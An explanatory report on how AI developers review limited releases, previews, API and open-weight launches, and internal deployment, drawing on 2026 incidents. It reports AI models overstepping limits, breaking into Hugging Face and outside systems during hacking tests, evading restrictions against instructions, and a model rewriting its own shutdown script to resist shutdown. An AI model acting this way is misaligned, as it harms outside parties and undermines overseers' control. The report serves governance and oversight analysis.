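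The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation is enough to justify caution, because someone who can turn a known flaw into a working attack can do a lot of damage before everyone has installed the fix.

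Anthropic published a system card describing the risks of Mythos Preview while only a few organisations had access to the model. A published safety report therefore doesn't mean that a model has launched publicly.

It is less clear that Anthropic's current policy, which took effect three months later, would require such a publication. Its clause on significantly more capable models applies only when Anthropic deploys them "publicly". The public couldn't sign up for Mythos Preview, so the clause wouldn't cover it under the ordinary meaning of that word.

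Even if a partner release counted as public, Anthropic might not have had to analyse hacking, the danger that worried it most. The clause doesn't list hacking among its risks, though an analysis of how a misaligned model might do harm could cover it.

By contrast, OpenAI's term "externally" plainly includes partners. California's exception for evaluation probably wouldn't apply, since the partners were securing their own systems and not mainly helping Anthropic test its model. The table shows how three phrases would apply to the launches in this section, whichever company made them.

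| Wording | Bing in India | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First release or downstream deployment" (Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board) | Covered, on the natural reading | Probably covered | Covered |
| "Publicly" deployed (Anthropic) | Probably covered, since members of the public used it | Unclear | Covered |
| Deployed "externally" (OpenAI) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

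A small release doesn't necessarily need a smaller review. Having fewer users limits the harm from a rude chatbot, but if a model can break into computers, a single careless or dishonest partner may be enough to cause serious harm. For Mythos Preview, the more useful questions were how Anthropic chose its partners, how they protected their accounts, and whether Anthropic could see what they did with the model.

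Limiting access was Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse. If reviewers conclude that a model is acceptable for vetted defenders, that conclusion doesn't carry over to general availability, where the vetting is gone and the developer has to replace it with something else. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June 2026, it added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Reviewers should treat the move from a partner programme to general availability as a new deployment, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

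### Previews and the "experimental" label

Companies argue, with good reason, that previews are useful because users do things testers don't think of. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," the Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Bing Chat's preview partly supports him. After it began, Microsoft said it had discovered a new use for the chatbot, "social entertainment", which Digital Trends took to mean provoking it for fun. Microsoft then drastically shortened conversations.

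NYU Stern argues the opposite, that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, this would rule out most launches, since no amount of testing finds every fault. But the Indian test weakens Mehdi's argument as well, because testing on the public is worth its risks only if the company learns from it. One user in that test described the problem on Microsoft's own forum, and the chatbot still behaved in a similar way when the preview opened in February.

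Google used the argument for exempting previews to explain a missing safety report. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, with the label "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days Google extended it to people with free accounts, still without a model card.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, explained to TechCrunch in early April that an experimental release was a way to put a model out in a limited form, collect feedback and improve it before a production launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and had people attack it, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

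Doshi's explanation treats testing and publication as separate duties. By her account, Google had tested the model before release and was only postponing publication. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but outsiders could not check what Google had tested or found, even though anyone with a free account could use the model.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. This was earlier than Doshi's explanation had suggested, since the model didn't become generally available until 17 June. If Google had waited until then, the public would have used the model for 12 weeks without a card.

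Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the card contained very little and came too late, so nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. The first version didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. Google published fuller results in the following weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. The company replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

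A company can put a date on a model card and issue a short addendum when the model changes. This addresses Google's best argument, which is that an experimental model may soon change and make a detailed report out of date. Nearly every model now changes this way. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-4o five times in less than a year. If a company based its release decision on results, it must have some before the release.

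The word "experimental" describes how finished the developer considers the model, but it doesn't limit who can use the model or what they can do with it. Doshi called such releases limited, which may have been accurate for the first few days, but not after Google opened the model to free users. Any exemption for experimental models should therefore end once more than a fixed number of people have access.

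Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and published its model card at launch. Developers of models covered by California's law would now risk violating it if they waited until general availability to publish the required report, because the duty starts with the first outside user and the law has no separate category for previews.

### What a reviewer should ask about a limited release

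A reviewer can conclude very little from words such as "test", "partner" and "preview", and needs to know what the release is like in practice. Four facts matter most, and the three launches differ on all of them.

| | Bing in India | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many users? | Members of the public; Microsoft gave no number in the replies above | Selected organisations | Anyone with a free account, within days |
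| Did they know they were testing? | Reportedly not that the model was GPT-4 | Yes | The label told them |
| Could the developer withdraw access? | Microsoft could, but OpenAI probably couldn't | Yes, though partners keep what they have learned | Yes |
| What came back? | Complaints, at least one of them on a public forum | Reports of software flaws | User feedback for the next version |

**The number of users** determines how many people a fault can harm and how likely a test is to reveal it. Suppose a chatbot does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one such failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 conversations in a row without a failure, and someone has to check them carefully enough to notice one. If the product later has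 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily.

A reviewer should ask for the number and length of conversations as well as the number of accounts. A million short searches would have revealed little about Bing Chat's tendency to drift in long conversations. It also helps to set a maximum number of users in writing before the test starts. "A small test in India" could mean 500 people or five million, and without a limit it could grow from one to the other and still be called a test.

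**Whether users know they are testing** affects both fairness and the quality of the results. People who know that a model is unfinished can decide not to rely on it for medical advice, and they know that the company wants to hear about odd behaviour. A company may have a reason to withhold some details, since people who know they have a new model may use it differently, but it can still tell them that the product is experimental and how to report a problem. The Indian user who complained in November 2022 had to use a general support forum.

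Asking a partner is easier because there is a contract. The contract should state whether the partner is evaluating the model or using it for real work, and whether the partner's customers will encounter it. If a bank tests a model on its customers' questions, the bank has agreed to the test, but the customers may not know about it.

**Whether the developer can withdraw access** depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it on its own servers, it can cut off a user in minutes. If a partner runs it, the developer needs the partner's cooperation, and the reviewer should find out who can shut the test down at night or over a weekend. In India, the company that owned the search engine had also skipped the review, so OpenAI's safety staff could object but probably couldn't withdraw access themselves.

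Withdrawing access doesn't undo all of a test's effects. An organisation that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in widely used software still knows about the flaw after its access ends. Anything users publish from a test can also end up in training data, and the developer can't withdraw it. Mowshowitz argues that the Indian episode had permanent effects because the idea of Sydney ended up in the data used to train later models, though the test's effects are hard to separate from those of the much more famous conversations of February 2023.

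Whether the release is a test depends on **what data comes back**. A developer that calls a launch a test should be able to name the question it wants to answer, the records it will keep, the person who will read them and the result that would make it stop. For a chatbot, it might stop after ten confirmed threats against users, or after one case of detailed help with a weapon. If the developer sets the stopping rule before the launch, it can't quietly raise the limit when users like the product.

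A partner may refuse, for privacy reasons, to let the developer read its employees' conversations, particularly if they contain details of unfixed security flaws. The developer then knows less about misuse than it would with ordinary customers, and the review should count that against the release. The partner could instead run the developer's monitoring software on its own systems and report only the alerts.

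The results also have to reach the people who decide on the next stage. Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had helped inform its work on the new Bing. A reviewer in January 2023 could have tested that claim by asking Microsoft for the complaints from India and the change it had made in response to each.

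## API-only releases and downloadable weights

A company can limit who may use a model and choose the channel through which they reach it. The same weights can run inside a consumer app, behind an API or on a stranger's computer. The safeguards around the model differ between these channels even though its underlying abilities are the same, so a review of one channel may not hold for another.

### How an API changes the risks

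In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the system prompt, designs the interface and chooses the tools. Through the API, a customer's software sends requests to the model, and the customer makes most of those choices. The customer can also fine-tune some models on its own examples. It can then sell the result to people who may not know whose model they are using.

Customers can also automate their requests. Someone typing into ChatGPT might send 200 messages on a busy day, while a program that sends one request a second sends 86,400 a day. Automation matters most for misuse that relies on volume, such as writing a different scam message for every victim or trying an attack on thousands of websites.

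Such misuse is also harder to spot because OpenAI sees requests from a customer's account, which may serve thousands of people, and one dangerous user can go unnoticed among them. If OpenAI closes the account, it cuts off everyone else who uses it too.

An API-only release lowers some risks, at least on launch day. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was dangerous mainly in personal conversations, and few people have those directly through an API. Developers also tend to test a new model before they switch a product to it. But this protection lasts only until somebody builds a companion app on the API, and the AI company may not hear about the app until something goes wrong.

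| | Consumer app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standing instructions? | The AI company | Mostly the customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can fine-tune the model? | The AI company | Customers, if the company offers this | Anyone with the hardware |
| Can the company monitor use? | Yes | Partly, through customers' accounts | No |
| Can the company fix or withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No, because copies remain |

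When a model moves between an app and an API, a reviewer can usually reuse earlier tests of its dangerous abilities, provided they covered the highest settings and the tools that customers can connect. The safeguards need new tests, because a model that refuses a request under ChatGPT's system prompt may comply under a fraudster's system prompt or with none.

### GPT-4.1: developers first

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 April 2025 without a system card, even though the model was a clear improvement over GPT-4o. It scored 21.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that such gains made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also told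 TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing its safety testing, though he acknowledged that publishing them was voluntary.

OpenAI defended the launch in three ways over the following month. It first told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

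Later in April, a spokesperson answered questions for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* by pointing to two documents. One was a 2023 post on AI governance, in which OpenAI said it would prioritise testing "only on generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This category is very narrow, because it excludes a company's best model if a competitor has a better one.

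The other document was version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which asks whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. But that version is dated the day after GPT-4.1's launch, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes the launch of those models as the first under it. OpenAI was therefore explaining GPT-4.1's launch with a rule it had not yet applied to any launch.

The difference between the versions may matter because, according to Adler, version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If GPT-4.1 was a fine-tuned version of an older model, as CyberScoop's article implies, OpenAI may have launched it on the last day its policy promised such tests. Adler wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped the commitment, but he did not object to the company changing its mind about whether the tests were necessary.

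Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety, gave the best of the three explanations in May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. In a post quoted in Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*, he wrote that the model introduced no new kinds of input or output and no new way for people to use it, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that its safety considerations, "while substantial", differed from those of frontier models.

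This is a reasonable argument because OpenAI had tested o3, and its Safety Advisory Group had found that o3 did not reach High for biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 was no better than o3 at any of these, it didn't reach High either. But Heidecke compared the models' general intelligence, which doesn't show how they compare in each area. OpenAI also released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so its own staff could have made the comparison on launch day, but outsiders could not.

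All three explanations concern how capable GPT-4.1 was. OpenAI did not argue that it could skip the card because only developers had access, so the case isn't evidence that the company exempts API-only releases.

### What OpenAI published a month later

OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025, the day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. The hub is a web page with test results for OpenAI's models, including GPT-4.1. Neowin reported in *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* that the page at first held only some of the company's safety evaluations. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that the company planned to update the page alongside major model releases.

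The hub covered OpenAI's standard tests, such as whether a model produces harmful content, gives in to attempts to trick it, or makes things up. Heidecke said GPT-4.1 had done about as well as GPT-4o on such tests. The hub did not show whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, so the public still had no full account of its severe risks after it launched in ChatGPT.

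The results show that OpenAI had run some safety tests by 14 May, but not which of these it had run by 14 April. The missing system card doesn't establish that either. An outsider could criticise the company for its lack of transparency, but couldn't fairly conclude that it had launched GPT-4.1 without safety testing.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, ran its own tests in April. Its researchers built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules in its system prompt, then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting recommendations to the existing prompt didn't fix the problems and sometimes made them worse. The researchers got better results by writing a prompt from scratch, which took four to five hours.

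SplxAI benefits commercially when a new model looks insecure, and one chatbot is a narrow sample. Still, its finding is compatible with Heidecke's. OpenAI reported how the model did on its standard tests, while SplxAI tested a product that a customer might build. GPT-4.1 could be as safe as GPT-4o in general and still respond worse to instructions written for GPT-4o.

The order of publication looks backwards, because API customers would have benefited from the test results at least as much as ChatGPT subscribers but had to wait a month for them. They had to decide whether to move their products to GPT-4.1, and OpenAI was encouraging the move by comparing the model with GPT-4o in its marketing.

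### Deep research: ChatGPT first

Two months before GPT-4.1, OpenAI treated the API as the riskier channel. Deep research is an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Pro users had the tool for 23 days before OpenAI published its system card on 25 February, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans.

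In the card, OpenAI said it had done safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, though the public saw nothing of them for three weeks. It rated deep research's overall risk as Medium, which, as Goldman and Kahn note, was the highest level OpenAI's policy then allowed for a release.

OpenAI did not offer the deep research model through its API. TechCrunch reported that the company was reconsidering how to test for the risk that AI persuades people to change their beliefs or act on false ones. OpenAI thought the model was poorly suited to mass disinformation because it was slow and expensive to run, but before giving developers access, the company wanted to study how AI might tailor persuasive messages to individuals.

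OpenAI had good reason to keep the model out of the API at first. One person can use ChatGPT to write a misleading article, but sending a different version to each of a million voters takes automation, which an API makes possible. The delay also let OpenAI learn from slower, smaller-scale use.

Seven weeks later, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In June 2025, OpenAI brought deep research to the API.

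An AI safety researcher from another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that handling this risk through the terms of service seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. That difficulty is real, but the change also made OpenAI more dependent on monitoring for misuse, which is harder to investigate in the API because OpenAI may see a customer's account but not the people behind it.

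OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers through the API first and published results when the model reached consumers. It launched deep research to consumers first and delayed API access. Both choices can be right, because the models and the risks differed, but they show why "API-only" is a poor reason to skip a review. A reviewer has to ask whether automation, custom instructions or a large audience of ordinary people would make the particular danger worse.

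### Why downloadable weights need a separate decision

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. It isn't necessarily open source. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that open source in the strict sense also requires the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, argues that they widen access and make new research possible, but warns that once released "they cannot be contained".

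OpenAI's framework lists releasing weights as an example of a significant change in how it deploys an existing model. The reason is clear from the three kinds of claim that a Safeguards Report can make about malicious users:

1. **The model resists misuse.** It refuses dangerous requests, and attackers can't easily trick it into answering. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.
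2. **Monitoring catches misuse.** OpenAI detects dangerous users and stops them before they do too much harm. It can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.
3. **Only trustworthy people have access.** This claim fails as soon as anyone can download the model.

A Safeguards Report written for ChatGPT or the API may depend on all three, so OpenAI can't reuse it unchanged for a download. The framework also calls for stronger tests when OpenAI plans to release the weights. Testers should have the same access that attackers will have, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

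These rules would probably prevent OpenAI from releasing the weights of a model that had reached High for biology or cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misuse before such a model is available outside the company, and most of the usual ones would no longer work once someone had downloaded the weights. It also requires strong security to protect the weights from theft, which would be pointless if OpenAI then published them.

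OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If a competitor's dangerous model were already free to download, OpenAI could argue that releasing another would add little risk. It would still need some protection that still works after the model is downloaded, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

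### How OpenAI tested its open-weight models

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, saying that the company couldn't pull the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI first tested the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release and found that it did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in any of the three tracked categories. To simulate a capable attacker, OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The biology training included using a web browser for tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on practice challenges that required finding and exploiting weaknesses.

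The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these deliberately dangerous versions did not reach High. They performed worse than o3, which was also below High. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI published the results with the release.

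This is much better evidence than a test of the model's refusals. Few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or computing power, so most would probably get less out of the model than OpenAI did. But the tests covered only the techniques of August 2025. If somebody finds a much better way to train gpt-oss for hacking in 2027, OpenAI can't fix the problem with an update, because people can keep using the old copies. A downloadable model therefore needs a wider margin below the threshold than a model that OpenAI runs itself.

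OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the model. Anyone who offers gpt-oss as a public chatbot may need to add the filters and monitoring that OpenAI provides in ChatGPT. The release review covered the model, and each product built on it would need its own check.

### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API and also releases the weights of many of them. Its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December 2026, requires separate approvals for hosting a model and releasing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for the hosted service doesn't automatically allow DeepSeek to release the weights.

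DeepSeek's filters run on its servers and don't come with a download, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). In late November, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. A review of the hosted version alone would have greatly underestimated how often a downloaded copy might do this.

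DeepSeek assesses each release candidate in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled channels. Another Chinese report, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), gives the conditions for each of three levels.

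| Level in a risk area | Comparison | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the controlled frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
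| L3 | At or above the controlled frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, the company must prefer safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded. At every level, it promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Assessing each area separately is sensible because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best open model for hacking, which an average score would hide. DeepSeek also assesses every candidate, which avoids the circularity of waiting for somebody to notice a jump in capability before testing for one. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that all open-weight candidates must be tested without the service's safeguards.

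If DeepSeek only removes the filters, its tests are weaker than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, because the model still has its trained refusals, which an attacker can remove by fine-tuning. To find out what an attacker could do with the weights, DeepSeek would also need to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks.

A larger problem is that L1 depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor published the weights of a model that crosses DeepSeek's red line for biology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that also crosses the line would be classed as L1, which requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could even wait for such a release, which would move its own model from L2 to L1 without any change to the model.

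An attacker would often simply use the competitor's stronger model, so DeepSeek can reply that its own would add little danger. But a weaker model could be cheaper to run or easier to modify, which would put the same ability in more people's hands. The policy partly allows for this. When DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records both the model's marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the danger from the strongest available model, and its cumulative contribution, which is what it adds to the danger from all available models. DeepSeek would close the gap if it also applied the red-line analysis at L1, at least when the strongest open model is near a red line.

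The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek must keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes people from the teams that build the models and products. Its approval is therefore an internal decision, much like the process at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership then decides.

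DeepSeek requires a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, which is a simpler rule than OpenAI's promise to report on "major" deployments. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. Under this rule, a launch like GPT-4.1's would need a card whether or not the company considered the model frontier.

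However, the card need not include the full analysis of the safety margin, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits. For an L3 model, readers may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was. They can test the downloaded weights themselves, but if they find that DeepSeek was wrong, the company can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

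## Use inside the company before any launch

A developer's own staff have usually been using a model for some time before anyone outside the company gets access. A 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. During that time, a rule triggered by launch would not have required anyone to review the model, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release.

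### What a launch rule misses

A rule that requires a safety review only at launch does not cover everyday use by staff, automated research, training runs in which the model can use tools, or the safety tests themselves.

Everyday use can go wrong in ways that tests don't predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, the model did things that the pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also submitted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own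 work.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then restored access for some staff. The Preparedness Framework probably covered this model from the start. Its examples include an agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only staff use it, and this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The trigger for a review therefore seems to have been adequate, but the tests were not thorough enough. A company that reviews a model before staff use it still needs a way to withdraw it quickly.

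Automated research is riskier because a model's faults can carry over into the next model. Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) described two main dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A company might use a misaligned model (one that pursues something its developers didn't intend) for AI research and lose control of what it builds. Or a company might use AI research to pull far ahead of everyone else and gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. They found that there appeared to be no governance of internal deployment.

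The study relied on scenarios, legal analysis and comparisons with other industries because there were few incidents to examine in early 2025. In 2026, several models got around their developers' controls, which supports part of the first worry. These events are not evidence that a model has tampered with its successor, and they provide little evidence about the second worry.

In November, OpenAI gave three other reasons why training is dangerous, according to the Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than customers do, and the model takes huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually. As an example of scale, OpenAI mentioned using 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. If the agents can also use tools, a mistake may affect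 computers unrelated to the training.

Safety tests are themselves risky because they are meant to show how much harm a model can do. Testers weaken the model's safeguards and give it good tools, and in a hacking test they also give it a reason to hack. Requiring more testing before launch therefore creates more chances for something to go wrong before then.

The law does little about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) examined American and European rules from 2025 and identified three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Compliance checks happen at particular moments, while companies keep changing the models their staff use. And regulators know much less than companies do about the systems those companies use internally.

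Mythos Preview illustrates the second gap. California's summaries of risk from internal use are normally due every three months. If a developer sends a summary on 31 March and its staff start using a new model the next day, six weeks of internal use would end in mid-May, well before the next summary is due. The state might not learn of the model until its launch.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

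In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had told them to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

An internal OpenAI service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, 日本時事新聞 reports, and the company began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning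 shot" for itself and the world.

No trigger clearly covered the test. OpenAI's general rule applies to deployments, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company didn't plan to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. If the research model was also at High, the Preparedness Framework did not require safeguards during development, because that requirement starts at Critical.

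OpenAI's legal framework is only slightly more helpful. It covers internal models in some cases, including for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, which is roughly what happened. But under the framework, risk assessment "may" take place during development, so a review is allowed but not required. The test also wasn't a deployment under California's law.

The test was part of the safety process. A company has to run such tests to find out whether a model has reached High or Critical, so it must make them safe before it knows the result.

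OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company was testing its own safeguards, but the conclusion is plausible. If it is right, people who had never dealt with the research model were less protected from it than they would have been from a model that OpenAI sold. Testers may have to switch off a model's refusals to measure its hacking ability, but they can keep the monitoring and isolation in place.

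### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

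Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model's belief that it is attacking a practice target is a partial excuse, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The causes differ from those at OpenAI, where the models got past the isolation by a route the company didn't know about. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection that nobody had intended. A short check before each test, trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment, might well have prevented all four incidents, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI.

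Anthropic's policy had no trigger for such a check. Its 30-day clause applies only when an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but a badly configured test can be dangerous even with a model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, whether or not that model has launched. Testing a model already on sale isn't a new deployment, so the model's launch review would have come too early to examine the test.

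### Astra and the training pause

In response to the July incident, OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided, one type of work at a time, what could safely resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had not been involved in the July incident. This time the Critical threshold did trigger action, even though OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had reached it. The company paused work that didn't meet the new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

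Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The government therefore seems to have depended on the company to tell it even about a model that might be able to break into well-defended systems on its own.

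The Critical threshold is a good trigger once a company suspects that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't help before then. The stricter controls on Astra were a response to its test results, so they could not have applied during the evaluations that produced those results.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause was narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the company had not stopped all research, training or products, and that smaller-scale training and testing continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

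OpenAI also acknowledged in the August announcement that its monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". (Inference means running a model to get answers or actions from it.) OpenAI had concentrated the monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. A hacking evaluation is neither an internal deployment nor a training run, so it could easily have fallen outside this monitoring, although OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the July test had.

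A launch trigger has the same weakness. Someone decides in advance which activity is dangerous, and the problem then arises in one that seemed less dangerous.

Under the new system, small detectors check everything the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

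The next incident came on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, much longer than the August rules allowed if the alert was of the highest priority. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

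### Reviewing training before it continues

During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model is misaligned.

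OpenAI's proposed trigger, continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, is much better than waiting for a launch or a jump in capability, because the company always knows when it is about to continue a run. This trigger would have applied to the September incident if the model counted as frontier.

But it might not have applied to the July incident, which happened during an evaluation. A research model that a company never plans to sell might not count as frontier either, depending on who decides. If OpenAI turns these guidelines into a rule, the rule should explicitly cover dangerous tests.

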